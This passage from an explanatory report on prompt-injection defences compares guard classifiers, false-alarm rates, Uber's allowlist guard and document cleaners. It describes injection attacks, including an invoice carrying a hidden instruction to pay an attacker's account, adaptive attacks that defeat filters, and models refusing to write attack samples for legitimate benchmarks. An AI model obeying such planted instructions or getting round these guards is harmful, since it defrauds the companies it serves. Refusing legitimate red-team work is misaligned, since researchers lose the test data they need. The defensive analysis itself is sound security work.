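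Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that this filter missed to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. Azure's content filter stopped 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automated pattern check classified the tutor's replies and may have overlooked small leaks, but the first filter's miss rate of 46.34% clearly overstates how often a student would have got the answer.

### A near-perfect score on familiar attacks

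Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, describe a platform on which small firms can set up support chatbots without writing code. They tested its defences with 250 attacks and 250 real customer queries from an Australian retailer of table sports equipment. One defence is a guard prompt, a set of written instructions for the chatbot's own model to look for injections and refuse them. The other is GenTel-Shield, a trained classifier that checks text before it reaches the model.

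The guard prompt alone caught 99.6% to 100% of the attacks on three models. GenTel-Shield alone caught 81.6%. Together they caught all 250 attacks, and the reported precision of 99.6% implies one false block among the 250 customer queries. Without either defence, the models flagged or refused at most about 1% of the attacks. Some of the rest may still have failed, since a model can ignore a planted instruction and answer the question.

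Xie and colleagues adapted their 250 attacks to retail from the dataset that GenTel-Shield's developers had published with it, yet the classifier still missed nearly one in five. They refined the guard prompt by hand, testing it repeatedly against known injection patterns, and they warn that it may not work as well in other domains or on new attacks. Its score shows that a capable model can recognise familiar attacks when they are described to it, but a company should not expect 100% on its own mail. The guard prompt lengthened response times by between 3% and 13%. Xie and colleagues did not report how much time GenTel-Shield adds.

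### Why the same tool scores so differently

NeMo Guardrails blocked 0.1% of benign items in one study and 16.22% in another. Part of the reason is that NeMo is a framework in which the deployer chooses the model and writes the instructions for judging each item, so two companies that use it may have guards with very little in common. Koutidis and colleagues ran it on a 14-billion-parameter open model with a question about log lines, while Maiorano ran it on GPT-4.1 with rules for a tutor.

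The benign items differ even more. A log line seldom asks anybody to do anything, whereas students, like customers and suppliers, make requests all the time. Guards tend to mistake such language for an attack, and supplier mail is full of phrases like "please disregard our previous invoice". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. One guard, Granite, wrongly blocked 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of prompts with three. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a layered defence wrongly interfered with 5.7% of legitimate documents, mostly because they contained ordinary instructions, as technical manuals do.

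This habit may come from the training data, since a classifier trained on keyword-based labels will learn to react to keywords. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, had a large model re-examine the labels of 48,218 texts, mostly from public safety datasets, and then checked samples by hand. They changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from violation to acceptable and only 341 from acceptable to violation. They work for a company that sells guards. Their data covers toxicity, sexism and privacy as well as injection, so the share of wrong labels for injection alone could be different.

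Using a stronger model as the guard does not remove the trade-off between missed attacks and unnecessary blocks. *SkillHarm* (2026) had two recent models watch an agent and decide at each step whether to block it. GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 4% to 12% of successful attacks, depending on their type, but it blocked 40% to 42% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 missed 36% to 44% of successful attacks and blocked 14% to 26% of the runs without a successful one. Some of the blocked runs may have contained failed attacks, and blocking those would have done little harm.

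Training a filter on the kind of text the company handles can greatly reduce false blocks. Chen's guard screens questions about Chinese law and compliance, which often mention crimes for legitimate reasons. Before training on such questions, the guard wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate ones; afterwards it flagged one. It detects harmful content rather than injection, but false blocks have much the same cause in both cases.

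### Ten malicious documents in 100,000

Suppose a larger company processes 100,000 documents a day, of which 10 are malicious. With the security-log proxy's recall of 94.5%, the guard catches 9 or 10 of them. With its false-block rate of 0.1%, it also blocks about 100 of the 99,990 harmless documents. Roughly 9% of the blocked documents are therefore malicious.

If π is the share of documents that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-block rate, the share of alarms that are real is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When attacks are this rare, f matters far more than r. Raising recall from 94.5% to 100% would add about one real alarm every two days, while halving f would remove 50 false ones every day.

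| Guard | Benign items blocked in the study | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, security logs | 1 of 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 8.6% |
| Guard prompt and GenTel-Shield, retail chatbot | 1 of 250 | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, tutoring | 4 of 111 | 6.2 | 3,600 | 0.17% |
| NeMo balanced, tutoring | 18 of 111 | 10 | 16,200 | 0.06% |

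If checking an alarm takes two minutes, the first guard creates between three and four hours of work a day, and the last creates about 540 hours, which no company would keep up for long.

These projections rest on very few benign items. Maiorano's 95% confidence interval for NeMo's balanced setting is 9.01% to 23.42%, or about 9,000 to 23,400 false alarms a day. For Prompt Guard 2 it is 0.90% to 7.21%, or about 900 to 7,200. Even NeMo's permissive setting, which blocked no benign items in the study, could still produce about 2,700 a day. None of the studies used the kind of business documents the company receives.

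A company can work backwards to find the false-block rate it needs. For half of the alarms to be real at 94.5% recall, the guard may wrongly block no more than 9 or 10 of the 99,990 harmless documents, or about 0.01%. Showing with reasonable confidence that a guard meets this standard would take about 32,000 harmless documents with no false blocks. Few published tests are close to that size, but the company in this example receives that many documents in a morning. It can run the guard on live traffic for a few days without letting it block anything, and count what it would have blocked.

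The company can also make false alarms less disruptive. A flagged invoice, for example, could go to a clerk instead of quarantine. Entering the payment by hand would take a few minutes, and the supplier would still be paid.

Volume also affects running costs. Checking 100,000 documents a day at 14 seconds each would take about 16 machines running around the clock, each like the one Koutidis and colleagues used. At Maiorano's price of $12.50 per 1,000, the checks would cost $1,250 a day. Prompt Guard 2, at 74 milliseconds per document, would check them all on one machine in about two hours.

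### When live data differs from the calibration data

All of this assumes that the guard's error rates stay constant. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested this assumption. They trained several classifiers on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then used another 149 prompts to set a fixed threshold for each classifier. They ran the classifiers on new prompts from the same datasets and on three collections from elsewhere. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a widely used text model that they had fine-tuned, fell from 96.4% on the original datasets to between 66.6% and 75.0% on the three other collections. Random guessing would score 50% on those collections, since half the prompts in each are attacks.

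They also measured how many attacks each classifier could catch at a false-block rate of 5%. This test is generous because they set the threshold separately for each collection, with the answers already known.

| Test data | RoBERTa | Word-frequency model | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 95.7% | 62.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 58.3% | 27.8% | 20.6% |
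| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 34.8% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| A standard injection benchmark | 30.8% | 15.5% | 33.3% |

Akinrele and Gowda compared three classifiers, including LLM Guard, a ready-made product built on a Protect AI classifier, which they used without further training. LLM Guard did best on the standard benchmark but caught almost no attacks in the collection whose harmless prompts looked like attacks. A simple model that only counts words and word pairs did best on that collection. No classifier did best on every test, so a company can choose one from a published ranking only if the test resembles its own traffic. The training set was small, and a classifier trained on far more data might do better.

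Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, offers an explanation for such drops. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, trained detectors on 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one whole dataset out of the training and tested on that. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It may learn, for example, that anything formatted like an old corporate email is harmless, which is dangerous if it is used to protect a mailbox. Fomin's detectors read a model's hidden states, but a classifier that sees only text can take the same shortcut.

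Calibration sometimes carries over to new data. The organisers of LLMail-Inject, a public contest in attacking an email assistant, set their detectors' thresholds on small collections of mostly synthetic email, aiming for a false-block rate of 5%. According to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the rates on 1,000 real Enron emails were between 0% and 5.7%. That is reassuring about harmless mail, but a 5% rate on 100,000 documents a day would still produce 5,000 false alarms.

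Ordinary changes in a company's mail can cause drift. Suppose the accounts department chooses a threshold that only 0.1% of its harmless mail exceeds. A few months later it signs up equipment suppliers who attach installation manuals, and 3% of the manuals exceed the same threshold. If manuals make up a tenth of the harmless mail, the false-block rate rises to 0.39%, almost four times what it was, though neither the guard nor the attackers have changed. A separate threshold for manuals would solve this if the gateway can identify them.

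Because nearly all live documents are harmless, the company can reset its threshold from live scores without labelling anything. For example, it could review the 100 highest-scoring documents each day and let the threshold move with the scores. This keeps the workload steady but doesn't show how many attacks are among the 100. To learn that, the company has to plant test attacks in copies of recent documents and see where they rank.

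### Attackers who adapt

Published filters have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than on fixed tests, and Fomin cites a 2025 study in which such attackers got past twelve recent defences. Defenders of filters reply that they still stop low-effort attacks, and LLM Guard's results partly support this, since it did comparatively well on conventional injections and badly on harder ones. Many of the injections that reach a shared mailbox are probably copied text sent to thousands of companies at once. Blocking them leaves less for the other defences to handle and forces an attacker to spend time on a particular target. But a low miss rate on these common attacks doesn't show that a filter will stop a determined fraudster, because filters are worse at catching harder attacks.

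A guard that is itself a language model reads the same hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guards against jailbreaks, found that injections aimed at the guards themselves did not break them. It tried only a limited set of attacks, so the danger may still exist, even if it is smaller than it sounds.

### Streamed answers

Many applications show a model's answer word by word as the model produces it. An output check such as the one in the security-log proxy needs the complete answer, so the gateway must hold the answer back until the guard has read it. Until then, the user sees a blank screen. Avinash and colleagues note that delays also add up when a company chains several checks.

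The alternative is to check the answer in pieces and release each one as it passes. The guard then has to classify a sentence before it is complete, and a bank account number may be split between two pieces so that neither looks suspicious. Overlapping the pieces helps catch split numbers. Withdrawing text after the user has seen it works for an offensive remark but not for a leaked secret, and any software receiving the text may already have acted on it.

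For the accounts-payable assistant, the sensible compromise is to hold only tool calls and supplier emails for a check. A tool call is useless until it is complete, and nobody expects to receive an email word by word, so holding them delays them only by the time the check takes. The company could stream the clerk's summary, as long as the application displays it as plain text and does not load images or links from it.

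### A second company that reads the data

A guard has to read all the text it screens, so an outside vendor that hosts one receives supplier emails, bank details and contract terms it may not have handled before. Installing a toolkit on the company's own server does not necessarily prevent this. In the tutoring study, the NeMo software sent every question to GPT-4.1 on Azure. Sending data to the provider that already runs the company's main model adds little exposure, but a separate guard vendor needs its own review.

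In the EU and the UK, a vendor that handles personal data on a company's behalf is a data processor, and the law requires a contract that binds it to the company's instructions. The contract should state whether the vendor may train its products on customers' text. Guard makers have reason to want that text because realistic examples are scarce. Avinash and colleagues supplemented their public datasets with private text from businesses.

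A vendor may keep blocked items to improve its guard. At the error rates of the security-log proxy, more than 90% of those items would be ordinary business documents, so the company needs to know how long the vendor keeps them, who can read them and whether deletion covers backups. It also needs to check where the guard runs. A promise to keep customers' data in one country does not hold if the main model is there but the guard or the vendor's support staff handle that data elsewhere.

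Sending less data reduces all of these problems. Australian privacy rules stress collecting no more than necessary, and Xie and colleagues had their platform remove obvious personal details from documents before the chatbot could search them. A gateway can similarly replace details such as account numbers with placeholders in the guard's copy and send the original only to the main model, because an injection guard rarely needs the real values to detect instructions. The company then has to calibrate the guard's threshold on text with placeholders, because that is what the guard will receive.

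Running a small classifier on the company's own server avoids the second vendor, but the company still depends on the classifier's developer. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a test of guards on legal contracts, notes that downloading Prompt Guard requires approval and that the repository of Protect AI's second classifier is archived. A company that installs an archived classifier should expect to handle new attacks itself. Some companies build and run their own guard, as Uber does for its customer-facing agents.

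## Uber's guard for customer-facing agents

Uber built its own guard for the agents that talk to its customers. In *Persona Guardrail*, an October 2026 paper, its engineers explain the guard's design, test the guard on their own benchmark, and describe the work of running it. They assume the attacker is a customer who can send any message and read the replies but can't alter the agent's tools, documents or memory.

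Uber describes what each agent is for and blocks everything else, whereas most filters look for signs of an attack. For example, a ride-booking assistant isn't meant to give medical advice, so the guard can block a request for it without having to detect whether the customer means harm.

### Writing down what an agent is for

The engineers call this description the agent's functional boundary. In principle, it divides all possible messages into those the agent should process and those it should reject. Nobody can list every message, so Uber describes kinds of requests in ordinary language and calls them intents. An allowlist contains the intents an agent should serve, and a blocklist contains those it should refuse, such as known attack techniques. The team that owns an agent decides whether it should also refuse harmless off-topic questions. Each agent has an allowlist and a blocklist for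 customers' messages and another pair for its own replies.

A language model drafts the first allowlist from the agent's code, system prompts, tools and product requirements. The guard then runs in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic without blocking anything, and Uber adds legitimate kinds of request that the draft left out. The engineers also look for intents that appear on both lists, because contradictory rules make the guard's decisions less certain.

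A team is more likely to notice an incomplete allowlist than an incomplete blocklist. If the team adds a feature and forgets to update the allowlist, the guard turns away customers who ask for the feature, and some of them will complain. A new attack that is missing from a blocklist gets through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### From the customer's message to the reply

Suppose a customer asks the ride-booking assistant to move tomorrow's pickup to eight o'clock. The guard's model receives the message before the agent does, along with fixed instructions and the agent's lists, and returns one token meaning allow or block. If the guard allows the message, the agent looks up the booking, calls whatever tools it needs and drafts a reply. The same guard model then checks the draft against the lists for replies, which rule out confidential information, unsafe content and claims to abilities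 the agent does not have.

The customer has to wait for both checks, because neither could block anything if it ran in the background. The agent may take many steps between the two checks, and the guard does not inspect any of them.

### Why Uber hosts the guard itself

The engineers considered four designs. The first compares each message's embedding with those of stored examples, which is fast but requires maintaining a set of examples for every agent. The second is a fine-tuned classifier, which did well on agents in its training data but worse on new ones. The third uses stored examples for the easy messages and a language model for the rest, so it needs two systems. They chose the fourth, a language model that receives the lists with each message, because Uber can then change an agent's policy by editing text. The paper rates the designs only as low, medium or high on each criterion,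 so the size of the differences is unclear.

Uber wanted at least 90% of guard calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds. Models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not consistently meet this target because of delays in the network and the providers' serving systems. Uber's engineers give no timings for these models, but a speaker from the delivery company DoorDash, in a talk published by InfoQ, put the average language model call at 2 to 10 seconds, which is far too slow for checking live chat.

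That left models with downloadable weights, which Uber could run on its own hardware. The engineers tested five Qwen models on queries to one representative production agent. The legitimate queries came in three sets: the most frequent ones, a random sample and a larger collection.

| Model | Legitimate queries approved | Off-topic queries approved | Generic attacks approved | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
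| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

The smallest model blocked about half of the most frequent legitimate queries, too many for customer service. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which blocked almost none but let through 15% of the generic attacks, the highest share of the five models. The paper gives a figure for attacks tailored to the agent only for the smallest model, which let through 18%.

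Qwen3-VL-30B missed half as many generic attacks and blocked slightly more legitimate queries, but took 55 milliseconds longer. Uber thought that was too slow for a customer chat with two checks per message. A clerk who prepares payments in batches would not notice the delay, so a company with that workload could reasonably choose the slower model, or even use a closed API for the guard.

### Keeping each check under a tenth of a second

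A language model first processes the whole input, a stage called prefill, and then generates its output one token at a time. Uber's guard outputs a single token, so prefill accounts for nearly all of the delay.

About 93% of the input tokens are instructions and policy that open the prompt and stay the same from one request to the next. The server stores the model's intermediate results for this passage in a prefix cache and reuses them, so the model has to process only the remaining 7% or so. The fixed text has to come first because stored results are valid only up to the first token that differs. A router sends each request to a machine that already has the results for the right passage in its cache.

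The chosen model also does little computation for its size. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Uber stores the parameters as 8-bit numbers to reduce the computation further.

On one accelerator (a processor for running AI models), the median guard call took 19 to 25 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests per second. Nine in ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. At 30 requests per second, the slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds. These timings exclude network and application time, which may partly explain why they are much lower than the 95-millisecond median in the model comparison. Two median calls add about 40 to 50 milliseconds to a customer's wait. The security-log proxy took about 14 seconds on its single computer.

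Speed also depends on a limit of 4,096 tokens per prompt. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens and 2.1% exceeded the limit. The system rejects these longer prompts before they reach an accelerator, so the guard model never checks them. The limit stops attackers from overloading the guard with huge messages or hiding malicious text beyond the part it processes, but it also blocks customers who paste in a long, honest account of a problem.

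Uber says the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions, which is hard to reconcile with its rejection of overlong prompts. If most of those prompts are legitimate, these rejections alone exceed 1%, so Uber presumably doesn't count them as wrongful blocks. A company that handles contracts would exceed the length limit far more often than Uber does, and would have to split its documents.

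### Testing the allowlist

The engineers built a benchmark called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation) to measure the guard. Its 2,180 labelled messages concern four invented agents, which respectively handle office files and email, Slack messages, banking, and travel. Their descriptions come from AgentDojo, an existing agent-security benchmark. Some messages are customers' requests and others are agents' replies. The hardest off-topic messages are valid requests sent to the wrong agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the bank. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote many of the legitimate messages but refused to write attacks, so the engineers generated most of the attacks from templates.

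The main comparison uses 2,000 of the messages, 996 of which the guard should block. Uber's false-approval rate is the share of those 996 that the guard lets through, whether they are attacks or off-topic.

| What the guard receives | Accuracy | False approvals | False blocks | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
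| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Allowlist, revised once | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

Most of the improvement came from catching more off-topic messages. With the revised allowlist, the guard wrongly approved 47 messages instead of 249. The published detection rates imply that about 180 of the 202 additional catches were off-topic messages and about 22 were attacks. The guard already caught most attacks with the general description. A company would therefore gain a great deal from an allowlist if it worried mainly about its agent wandering off topic, but less if it worried only about injection.

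The blocklist alone did badly because it mostly lists attacks, so it misses well-formed requests for the wrong service. Adding it to the allowlist reduced false approvals from 47 to 20 but raised false blocks from 36 to 82. The engineers conclude that the allowlist works best by itself. On a test where half the messages deserve blocking, the choice is closer than they suggest, since the combination missed about 4 attacks instead of 15. But real traffic is overwhelmingly legitimate, so the extra false blocks would do far more harm in practice. Uber's production system nevertheless includes a central blocklist of attack patterns that applies to every agent, so an attack found against one agent has to be added only once to cover them all.

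The labels in PAGE come from the same allowlists that the guard receives, so the benchmark measures how well the model applies a list and can't show whether the list is wrong. The comparison is also a little unfair to the guard with only a general description, because it was scored against allowlists it never received. Some of its "errors" may be reasonable judgments about what a banking agent should do.

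Uber checked whether revising the allowlist had merely fitted it to the test messages. The engineers split the messages into separate parts and scored each version on a part they had not used to write it. Over three versions, accuracy on these unseen messages rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%. The third version cut false approvals from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised false blocks from 2.7% to 3.9%. All the parts came from the same sources and templates, so results could be worse on other kinds of messages.

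The results also varied by agent. With the revised allowlist, the guard wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate travel messages and 6.4% of legitimate banking messages. It also caught 93.4% of attacks on the banking agent, the lowest rate among the four agents. Banking is the closest of the four to accounts payable, so the averages probably overstate how well the guard would work there.

In a further test, six strong models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, tried to get past the guard and could try again after a failure. Even when the attackers had the exact wording of the allowed intents, the guard blocked more than 85% of the attacks from the most capable attacker. It blocked at least 90% in all other conditions. Attackers that knew there was a guard did no better when they also knew which model it used. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attempts, and a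 human attacker would not refuse.

### Error rates on traffic without labels

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% across its agents in production. Both rates are lower than in the benchmark, but they describe different traffic, and Uber does not publish how many interactions it checked or how many were attacks. The false-allow rate could be low because most forbidden messages are plainly off-topic. It is not a reliable measure of how often the guard misses prompt injections, especially since the same model let through 15% of the generic attacks in the earlier comparison.

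Live messages aren't labeled as inside or outside an agent's boundary, so a company can count how many its guard blocks but not how many it should have blocked. Suppose 300 of 10,000 messages fall outside the boundary, and two guards each block 200 messages. The first blocks no legitimate messages and misses 100 of the 300. The second blocks 150 legitimate messages and misses 250 of the 300. Both have a block rate of 2%, so a dashboard that displayed only this rate would make them look equally good.

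A sudden change in the block rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone is attacking the agent, that customers have started using a new feature that isn't on the allowlist, or that a policy update went wrong. Uber treats such changes, and disagreements between an old policy and a new one, as reasons to investigate.

To estimate the guard's real error rates, Uber uses a stronger model to judge a sample of interactions. This judge receives the agent's boundary but not the guard's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and guard disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

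For example, suppose the judge and the guard disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 messages, and reviewers find that the guard was wrong in 400 of them. The reviewers also check 500 of the 99,000 agreements and find one error. Scaled up to all the agreements, that one error becomes about 198, roughly a third of the estimated total. The estimate is shaky because one error in 500 is compatible with about 5 to 1,100 errors among the agreements. A company that wants a more precise estimate has to pay people to review more cases on which the two models agree.

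For every interaction, Uber logs the agent, the guard's decision, the policy version, the check involved, the delay and the final outcome. Its routine metrics contain no message text. For debugging and revision, it keeps a sample of the text with sensitive details removed or reduced, restricts who can read it, and deletes it after a set period. Recording the policy version lets an engineer work out which lists were in force when the guard refused a customer.

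### Changing the lists safely

Uber improves the guard mainly by rewriting the lists, without retraining the model. Each deployed policy is a frozen copy of an agent's four lists, so nobody can alter it by accident. To update a policy, the team edits a clone of its lists.

The team drafts new policy wording from one set of errors and tests it on others. A model may group the errors and propose wording, but it can't change the labels, approve its own proposal or edit the live policy. Messages from the same conversation or attack campaign stay in the same set. Otherwise a draft could pass because the test included near-copies of attacks the team had used to write it.

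A draft must then meet fixed thresholds on three collections: clear-cut cases that no update should get wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of live traffic. A person who did not prepare the change reviews it. The draft then runs in shadow mode beside the current policy. If its decisions are good enough, it begins to block messages in a limited rollout before it replaces the old policy. If anything goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous version. Because the lists are configuration, not code, none of this requires a new release of the software that runs the model.

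This discipline is probably the easiest part of Uber's system for other companies to adopt. A company that buys its guard can still freeze the settings, test changes in shadow mode and keep the last working version ready. The demanding part is the staff time needed to review errors and approve every change for every agent. A business that adds suppliers and document formats each month will have many changes to approve.

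### What the guard would miss in accounts payable

This guard would miss the attack on the accounts-payable assistant, in which the printing firm's invoice contains a hidden instruction to use the attacker's bank account. When a clerk asks the assistant to prepare the week's payments, the guard allows the request because it is on the list. The assistant fetches the invoice and the vendor record, neither of which passes through the guard. The model then proposes a payment to the attacker's account in a tool call, which the guard does not inspect either. The assistant tells the clerk that £4,200 for the printing firm is ready for approval, and the guard approves this message too, because it is what an accounts-payable assistant should produce.

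Uber's engineers say they excluded indirect injection and tampered tools and memory from the evaluation, and did not run AgentDojo's tools or its indirect attacks. They note that the reply check may still catch an answer that an injection has visibly distorted, such as one that lists another supplier's bank details, but the agent may already have acted by then.

The company could try running the guard on each invoice as it arrives. The results on PAGE are slightly encouraging, because the guard blocked 92.2% of its 180 mixed messages, each a valid request with something forbidden or off-topic attached. But these messages imitate people talking to an agent, and the longest had 152 words. An allowlist of customer requests does not describe what a normal invoice contains, so the company would have to write new lists and test them on its own documents.

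Even good lists would not show whether an account number is genuine. The assistant is meant to pay suppliers, and a payment to a fraudster looks much like any other. A rule that permits payments only to authorised accounts is useful only if the system applying it can check the vendor record.

The guard also judges each turn separately, so someone could spread a forbidden request over several messages that each look harmless. Uber's evaluation does not show that the guard stops such attacks. This gap matters for many customer service agents. Peng's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* describes one that remembers earlier turns and can trigger actions on an account.

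The guard would suit the accounts department better if suppliers could chat with the assistant about unpaid invoices. The supplier would then be the user, as in Uber's threat model, and the guard could block a request for a competitor's prices or bank details before the assistant looked anything up.

Uber's paper lists two planned extensions to the guard: checks that take earlier turns into account and checks on tool calls before they run. An agent can do a lot between the guard's two existing checks. According to Uber's *Solving the Agent Identity Crisis*, the company has made its thousands of internal services accessible to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Uber also has a separate system that monitors its agents and blocks unsafe actions. That system had been in production for ten months when Uber released it as open source, according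 to *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*

Uber may since have added hooks to its agents that request a verdict at critical points and enforce it before an action proceeds, according to Le Fil IA's *Le framework de sécurité IA d'Uber encadre les agents autonomes* (2026), a machine-written summary that no person reviewed before publication. Google offers a comparable check on tool calls in preview, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026). Le Fil IA also reports that an IT executive at the United Nations asked what happens with agents a company did not build, since it can't insert its own hooks into a vendor's product.

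## Cleaning retrieved documents before the model reads them

Uber's guard never receives the invoice, and a filter that does receive it usually accepts or rejects the whole document. Rejection is a problem when the company needs the document that contains the attack. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested Prompt Guard 2 on an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent completed 60.0% of its tasks without an attack and 20.8% under attack, because the guard discarded every tool result in which it found an injection, including the information the agent needed. A cleaner deletes the planted instruction and passes on the rest, so the company can still pay the printing firm.

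### A filter trained on planted instructions

DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, is a small language model that copies a document and leaves out any injected instructions. It receives the user's task and the untrusted text, and returns a cleaned version that the application sends to the main model with the task. The filter needs no access to the main model's weights or hidden states, so a company can put it in front of any closed API.

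The filter needs to know the task because documents contain many harmless instructions. One email in the AgentDojo benchmark is a to-do list for the week, and a filter that deleted every command would delete the whole email. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a filter without showing it the task. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, because the filter discarded everything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless sentences.

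The researchers trained the final version from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of tasks that each come with a text to work on. They made three attacked copies of each example by inserting the task from a different example into its text, and trained the model to output the text without the insertion. The insertion could appear anywhere in the text, including the start and end. They also kept the original examples in the training set so that the filter would learn to copy clean text in full.

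Early versions of the filter sometimes invented an ending for the document after deleting an injection, since language models learn to continue text. The researchers cut some of the training texts short to teach the filter to stop abruptly. The filter also sometimes repeated its output endlessly, which they fixed with a special token that marks the end of the data.

An invented ending would be a serious error in an invoice. The filter could also change a digit in an account number, because it writes a new copy of the document. A company can guard against both errors with ordinary software that checks whether the cleaned copy contains only words from the original, in the original order.

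DataFilter also needs a little work from developers. Tool results often arrive as JSON, a format that arranges data in named fields, and filtering a whole JSON record at once sometimes broke its syntax. Wang and colleagues therefore filter each field name and value separately, then reassemble the record. The filter also works poorly with long task descriptions, so the accounts-payable application should give it a short sentence about extracting payment details and leave out the company's standing instructions.

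### PromptArmor and the standard benchmarks

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the same job without any training. It prompts an off-the-shelf model to check a text for an injection and repeat any injected part. Software then finds those words in the original and deletes them. The model may alter spacing or punctuation when it repeats a passage, so the software allows any characters between the words. Everything outside the deleted passage stays unchanged, which is an advantage over DataFilter for invoices, but a loose match could delete some legitimate text too.

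Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the detector. The detector missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones, and the attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero. GPT-3.5, a weaker detector, missed 15.7% and wrongly flagged 11.2%. It had missed 60.2% before the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest open model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results when it answered without reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors.

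Wang and colleagues compared the two cleaners with GPT-4o as the main model. They had to rebuild PromptArmor because its code was not public, and they used GPT-4.1 as its detector. SEP, one of their benchmarks, consists of general tasks with an extra instruction planted in the text. For each benchmark where they tried several attacks, the table gives the highest success rate.

| Measure | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
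|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 42.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 38.6% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Attack success, SEP | 35.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 81.4% | 72.2% | 79.4% |

DataFilter adds an estimated cost of about $0.0005 and just under 0.6 seconds to an AgentDojo task, based on public hosting prices and speeds. With GPT-5.1 as the main model, this raises the task's cost by 3.7% and its time by 4.0%. With GPT-4o, which answers faster, the time rises by 17.5%. The filter has to write out everything it keeps, so filtering a long contract would take far more time and money than filtering the tool results in this benchmark.

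### Weaker results in other tests

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested both cleaners on 13 sets of tasks, including question answering, summaries and code, with a small Qwen model as the main model. Both did much worse than in their developers' own tests.

| Attack | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected task stated plainly | 56% | 50% | 37% |
| Several known tricks combined | 72% | 58% | 22% |
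| Revised in response to the defence | 99% | 92% | 58% |

One likely reason is that these injections fit the documents around them. Geng and colleagues had a model write each injection to suit its document, for example as a notice that the reader's subscription had expired. DataFilter was trained on insertions from unrelated tasks, which are easier to spot.

DataFilter also damaged clean documents. With no attack, it lowered the average task score from 0.74 to 0.63, while PromptArmor left the score unchanged. DataFilter made almost no difference on short question-answering tasks, but the main model's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.34 when it had to find one passage in a long text, and from 0.61 to 0.21 on code completion. A company that wants to clean contracts should therefore test the filter on its longest ones first.

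Wang and colleagues themselves report a still worse result, from an attack in which a strong language model keeps revising the injection with full knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases against DataFilter, 93% against PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. Some of the successful injections were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, which makes them hard to remove with a filter that keeps whatever the task seems to need. Shi and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of only 0.34% for PromptArmor against adaptive attacks, but they used a different and apparently weaker automated tool to generate them.

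### Marking, repeating and paraphrasing

Some cheaper methods need no trained filter. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Paraphrasing has a model rewrite the text in neutral language before the main model reads it.

The effect of spotlighting and sandwiching depends heavily on the main model. In Li and colleagues' tests, spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% on GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but raised it from 11.9% to 14.9% on Llama 3.3 70B. Sandwiching helped a little on GPT-4o and made Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly worse. Neither method greatly changed how many tasks the agents completed.

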